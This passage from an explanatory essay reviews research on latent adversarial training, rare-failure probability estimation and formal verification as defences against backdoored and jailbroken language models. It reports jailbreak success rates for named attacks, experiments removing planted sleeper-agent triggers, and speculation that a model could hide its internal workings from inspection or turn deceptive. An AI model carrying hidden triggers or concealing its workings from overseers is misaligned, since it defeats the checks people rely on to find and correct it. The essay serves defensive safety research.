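$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

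where ε limits the size of the change. Training alternates between an inner and an outer step.

1. In the inner step, the adversary runs the model on an input, calculates which direction of change raises the loss fastest, and moves the activations a little way in that direction. If the total change is larger than ε, the adversary scales it back to ε. It repeats this several times.
2. In the outer step, the developer keeps that change in place and adjusts the model's weights so that it gives the desired answer anyway.

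In this untargeted form, the adversary looks for any change that spoils the good answer. In the targeted form, the developer also supplies a bad answer ỹ, such as compliance with a harmful request, and the adversary makes that answer as likely as possible:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

The targeted form requires some idea of what the failure looks like but no knowledge of what triggers it.

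### Removing triggers without knowing them

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested untargeted latent adversarial training on failures that its training data did not demonstrate. They planted eight backdoors in each model, then trained it further on clean data using latent adversarial training, adversarial training on the inputs, or random changes to the activations as a control.

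For each method, they trained many models with different settings and looked at the best trade-offs between ordinary performance and robustness. The table shows how much more latent training improved these trade-offs than adversarial training on inputs did.

| Task | Test of robustness | Extra improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling images | 18 kinds of held-out attack | 68% |
| Labelling images | Triggers pasted into the picture | 68% |
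| Labelling images | Triggers that occur naturally in pictures | 1.5% |
| Detecting injuries in text | Attacks written by people | 1.1% |
| Detecting injuries in text | Planted triggers | 1.0% |

The injury task used Redwood's data, including attacks written by its contractors. It is the closest of these tests to the original argument, and latent training showed almost no benefit on it. For text, the competing method altered word embeddings, the numbers that represent each token when it enters the model, so the experiment doesn't show whether latent training works better than training on attacks that people wrote.

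Results for a chatbot, Llama-2-7B, were inconsistent. Latent training removed the planted triggers better with one dataset of conversations, and the rival method did better with another, although the triggers were the same. With some settings, all three methods strengthened a trigger's effect, even though none of the training examples contained the trigger. *Sleeper Agents* had found the same with ordinary adversarial training.

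Casper and colleagues chose which layer to attack partly by comparing how robust the resulting models were. They could do this because they had planted the triggers themselves. A developer worried about an unknown failure has no such test for choosing a layer.

### Targeted attacks on harmful behaviour

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues used the targeted form and got stronger results. They attacked four layers spread evenly through the model, changing the activations for the prompt but not for the answer.

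Their first experiment concerned jailbreaks. The table shows how often six published types of attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B before and after training. Refusal training teaches a model to prefer refusals over harmful answers. In the last column, the training also includes attacks on both the word embeddings and the deeper activations.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Embedding and latent attacks added |
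|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The average across the six attacks fell from 19.6% to 6.0% with refusal training and to 1.8% with the full method. The training used none of these attacks, so this is evidence for premise 5 as well as premise 3. The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

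The table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the deeper layers, because no Llama-3 model was trained with embedding attacks alone. The researchers made that comparison on Llama-2, where the full method gave the best average robustness. The success rates may also be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that for some attacks, most of the successes the automated judge counted were false alarms. But they also found ways to break the trained Llama-3 model by hand.

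On Llama-2, a method that searched for attacks in text needed 6,558 times as much computation as refusal training, while the full latent method, which searches activations, needed nine times as much. The latent method did at least as well on all but one measure. Searching activations may therefore be practical when training requires thousands of searches and searching text would take too much computation.

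The second experiment used five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors, so that a secret trigger made each model help with harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models to prefer harmless answers, with and without latent attacks, and never used the real triggers during training. Another model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. For four of the models, the average score with the trigger present was −8.6 before training, −4.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.0 with latent attacks added. Ordinary training slightly strengthened the fifth model's backdoor, while training with latent attacks removed most of the backdoor's effect.

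Sheshadri and colleagues overstate their result when they suggest that their method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. The four models scored about 4 without the trigger, so the trigger still made their answers somewhat worse. The adversary also had examples of harmful text to aim for. A developer can supply such examples for a known kind of harm, but would struggle to do so for sabotage that nobody has imagined.

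### Whether the behaviour is really gone

A further experiment tested whether training had removed dangerous knowledge or only suppressed it. Sheshadri and colleagues applied two existing unlearning methods to a 7-billion-parameter model, with and without latent attacks, to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. They then trained each resulting model up to 20 times on the same two relevant examples and measured how much of that knowledge returned.

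These are the scores on multiple-choice biology questions for one of the methods, gradient ascent. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | After unlearning | After retraining on two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 37.4% | 63.0% |
| Gradient ascent with latent attacks | 26.9% | 55.4% |

The original model scored 62.5%. Latent training had lowered the score almost to chance, but two examples restored about 80% of what the model had lost. Two examples could hardly have taught it so much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model. Across both methods and two subjects, retraining recovered an average of 59.9% of the lost performance with latent attacks and 74.7% without them. The lower figure is a real improvement in durability, but the extent of the recovery counts against the hope that the method removes the internal machinery behind a behaviour. Sheshadri and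 colleagues say their results do not yet confirm that it does.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) compares how latent adversarial training, ordinary safety training and adversarial training on word embeddings affect a model's refusals. The researchers attacked each model by removing a direction in its activations associated with refusing. The latent-trained model refused most often under this attack, and its refusals seemed to depend on a wider spread of internal features. However, the direction calculated from that model was the most effective one for attacking all three, so the training also made refusals easier for an attacker to locate.

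These experiments all used models with fewer than ten billion parameters and behaviour that researchers had planted or already knew about. Long tasks, hidden goals and failure rates as low as one in a million are still untested.

### How much freedom the adversary should have

The limit ε must be large enough for the adversary to reach the internal state that a real trigger would produce. If it is too large, however, the adversary can force failures that no input could cause.

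Suppose that a dangerous input x* exists. Latent training directly covers the state it produces only if some training input x satisfies

$$\|f(x^*)-f(x)\|\le\epsilon$$

A developer who doesn't have x* cannot measure this distance, so nothing tells them how large ε should be.

In a layer with 4,096 activations, an adversary with ε = 6.4 can change every activation by 0.1 or a single one by 6.4. Suppose one of these activations acts as a switch. It stays near 0 in ordinary use, rises to 50 when the trigger appears, and causes bad behaviour above 25. The adversary cannot push it past 25 directly. It could try to make small changes in earlier layers that add up to a large change at the switch, but a commenter under Jermyn's post points out that if the switch depends on factoring RSA-2048, finding those changes might be as hard as factoring the number.

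With ε at 30, the adversary could easily flip the switch, but it could also push the activations towards harmful words in a model that has no switch. In Jermyn's example, an adversary that can freely alter the last layer can make any model write "kill". Training against such an adversary does nothing to fix the model's own faults and may damage its ordinary performance.

Jermyn suggests that the adversary stay out of the last few layers, change no more than perhaps a tenth of the activations in any layer, and make no extreme changes. Developers could start with tight limits and relax them as the model becomes more robust. They can tell that the limits are too loose if the adversary always wins. It is harder to tell when the limits are too tight, because the adversary fails both when the model has become safe and when the limits prevent it from triggering a failure the model is still capable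 of.

Casper and colleagues also found no principled way to choose the size of the change, and described latent training as less predictable than adversarial training on inputs. Sheshadri and colleagues tried various limits on its size and kept those that worked.

Training might also push the model to make its internal workings harder to attack, a possibility that another commenter raised and Jermyn accepted. This is the problem Christiano warned about, except that an adversary replaces the person reading the model's activations. Jermyn thinks latent training has to begin before a model becomes deceptive. That may be too pessimistic for simple hidden behaviours, since Sheshadri and colleagues largely removed backdoors that had been planted before latent training began. But those models had no goal that gave them a reason to hide anything.

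### Lowering an estimated probability

In Hubinger's scheme, the adversary could propose the description "any input on which M acts unacceptably". The penalty would then be M's overall probability of failure, and the whole task would be to estimate it. Wu and Hilton reach a similar idea from their work on estimating the probability of rare outputs. If a developer can estimate the probability of a failure, they can try to lower that estimate through training.

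They argue that training a model to lower its estimated probability of failure generalises adversarial training. With importance sampling, the estimate comes from inputs that made the model fail, so lowering it means training on those inputs, which is ordinary adversarial training. If the search finds no failures, there are no such inputs to train on.

Activation extrapolation can provide a training signal before any failure occurs. The crudest version in their experiments looks at the gap between the highest-scoring token and the unwanted one. The model produces the unwanted token when the gap falls to zero. If the gap follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the estimated probability is

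$$\hat p=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, failure is five standard deviations away, and the estimate is about one in 3.5 million. If training widens the average gap to 12, the estimate falls to about one in a billion. The developer has calculated which way to adjust the model without ever seeing it fail.

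However, a lower estimate need not mean a safer model. Suppose one input in a million contains a trigger that always causes failure, and training widens the gap on all the others. The estimate falls to one in a billion while the true rate stays at one in a million or more. As in Christiano's warning, the estimate no longer measures the failure rate once the model has been trained to lower it. Better estimators might stay accurate for longer under such training, but the bell curve was barely better than guessing even before anyone trained a model against it.

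*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from ARC, where Wu and Hilton did this work, proposes estimating the risk over a distribution wide enough to give at least a small probability to every input that might occur in deployment. The distribution would then include the trigger, though the estimation method would still have to detect the trigger's effect. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) argues that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising for this than methods that only observe its behaviour. His example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

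ARC also notes a connection to latent adversarial training, which in a sense treats the model's internal states as the observed activations plus random noise. The limit ε is then a rough guess about which states are plausible. A more accurate model of the activations could instead give each state a probability, which might ease the dilemma. But if it were fitted only to ordinary activations, it could badly underestimate the probability of the state that a trigger produces. Training an AI model to lower the estimated probability of catastrophic failure is still a proposal, since the experiments only measured how accurate the estimates were.

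### Proving that no failure exists

Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that no input in a given set makes a system break a given rule. Such a proof would answer Rohin Shah's objection that an adversary can never know it has found every failure. It would also cover the RSA-2048 trigger, because it must hold even for inputs that nobody can construct.

A verifier calculates the range of values that each part of the network could take, because it cannot check inputs one at a time. These ranges are often too wide. Suppose two neurons pass on the same value, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only ranges calculates that it could be anything from −1 to 1. Such errors accumulate over many layers until the verifier cannot prove that a safe network is safe. More precise methods track how values are related,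 but the computation they need grows steeply with the size of the network.

The verifier in effect covers internal states that no input could produce, as does an adversary with too large an ε. It may therefore fail to prove something true, but unlike a gradient search, it doesn't overlook failures.

Verified networks are still small compared with language models. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a tool called Reluplex to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, usually proving that small changes to a particular picture will not change its label. The chat models in the latent training experiments have about seven or eight billion parameters.

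A proof also requires a precise statement of the rule. "Never help anyone build a weapon" is harder to write as mathematics than "the label must not change if no pixel changes by more than 1%." Christiano suggested using a trained model of the judge as the specification. This model could be very slow, because it would not have to run in deployment. But any failure that the judge misses would then count as proven safe.

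Shah thought the specification problem was a deal-breaker for verification on its own. He also expected a proof to require consulting the judge orders of magnitude more often than training does. Christiano replied that it need not if the rule is easy to satisfy and the model's main task is hard, because most of the effort would then go into learning the task. Shah accepted that the number of consultations was not always a clear obstruction.
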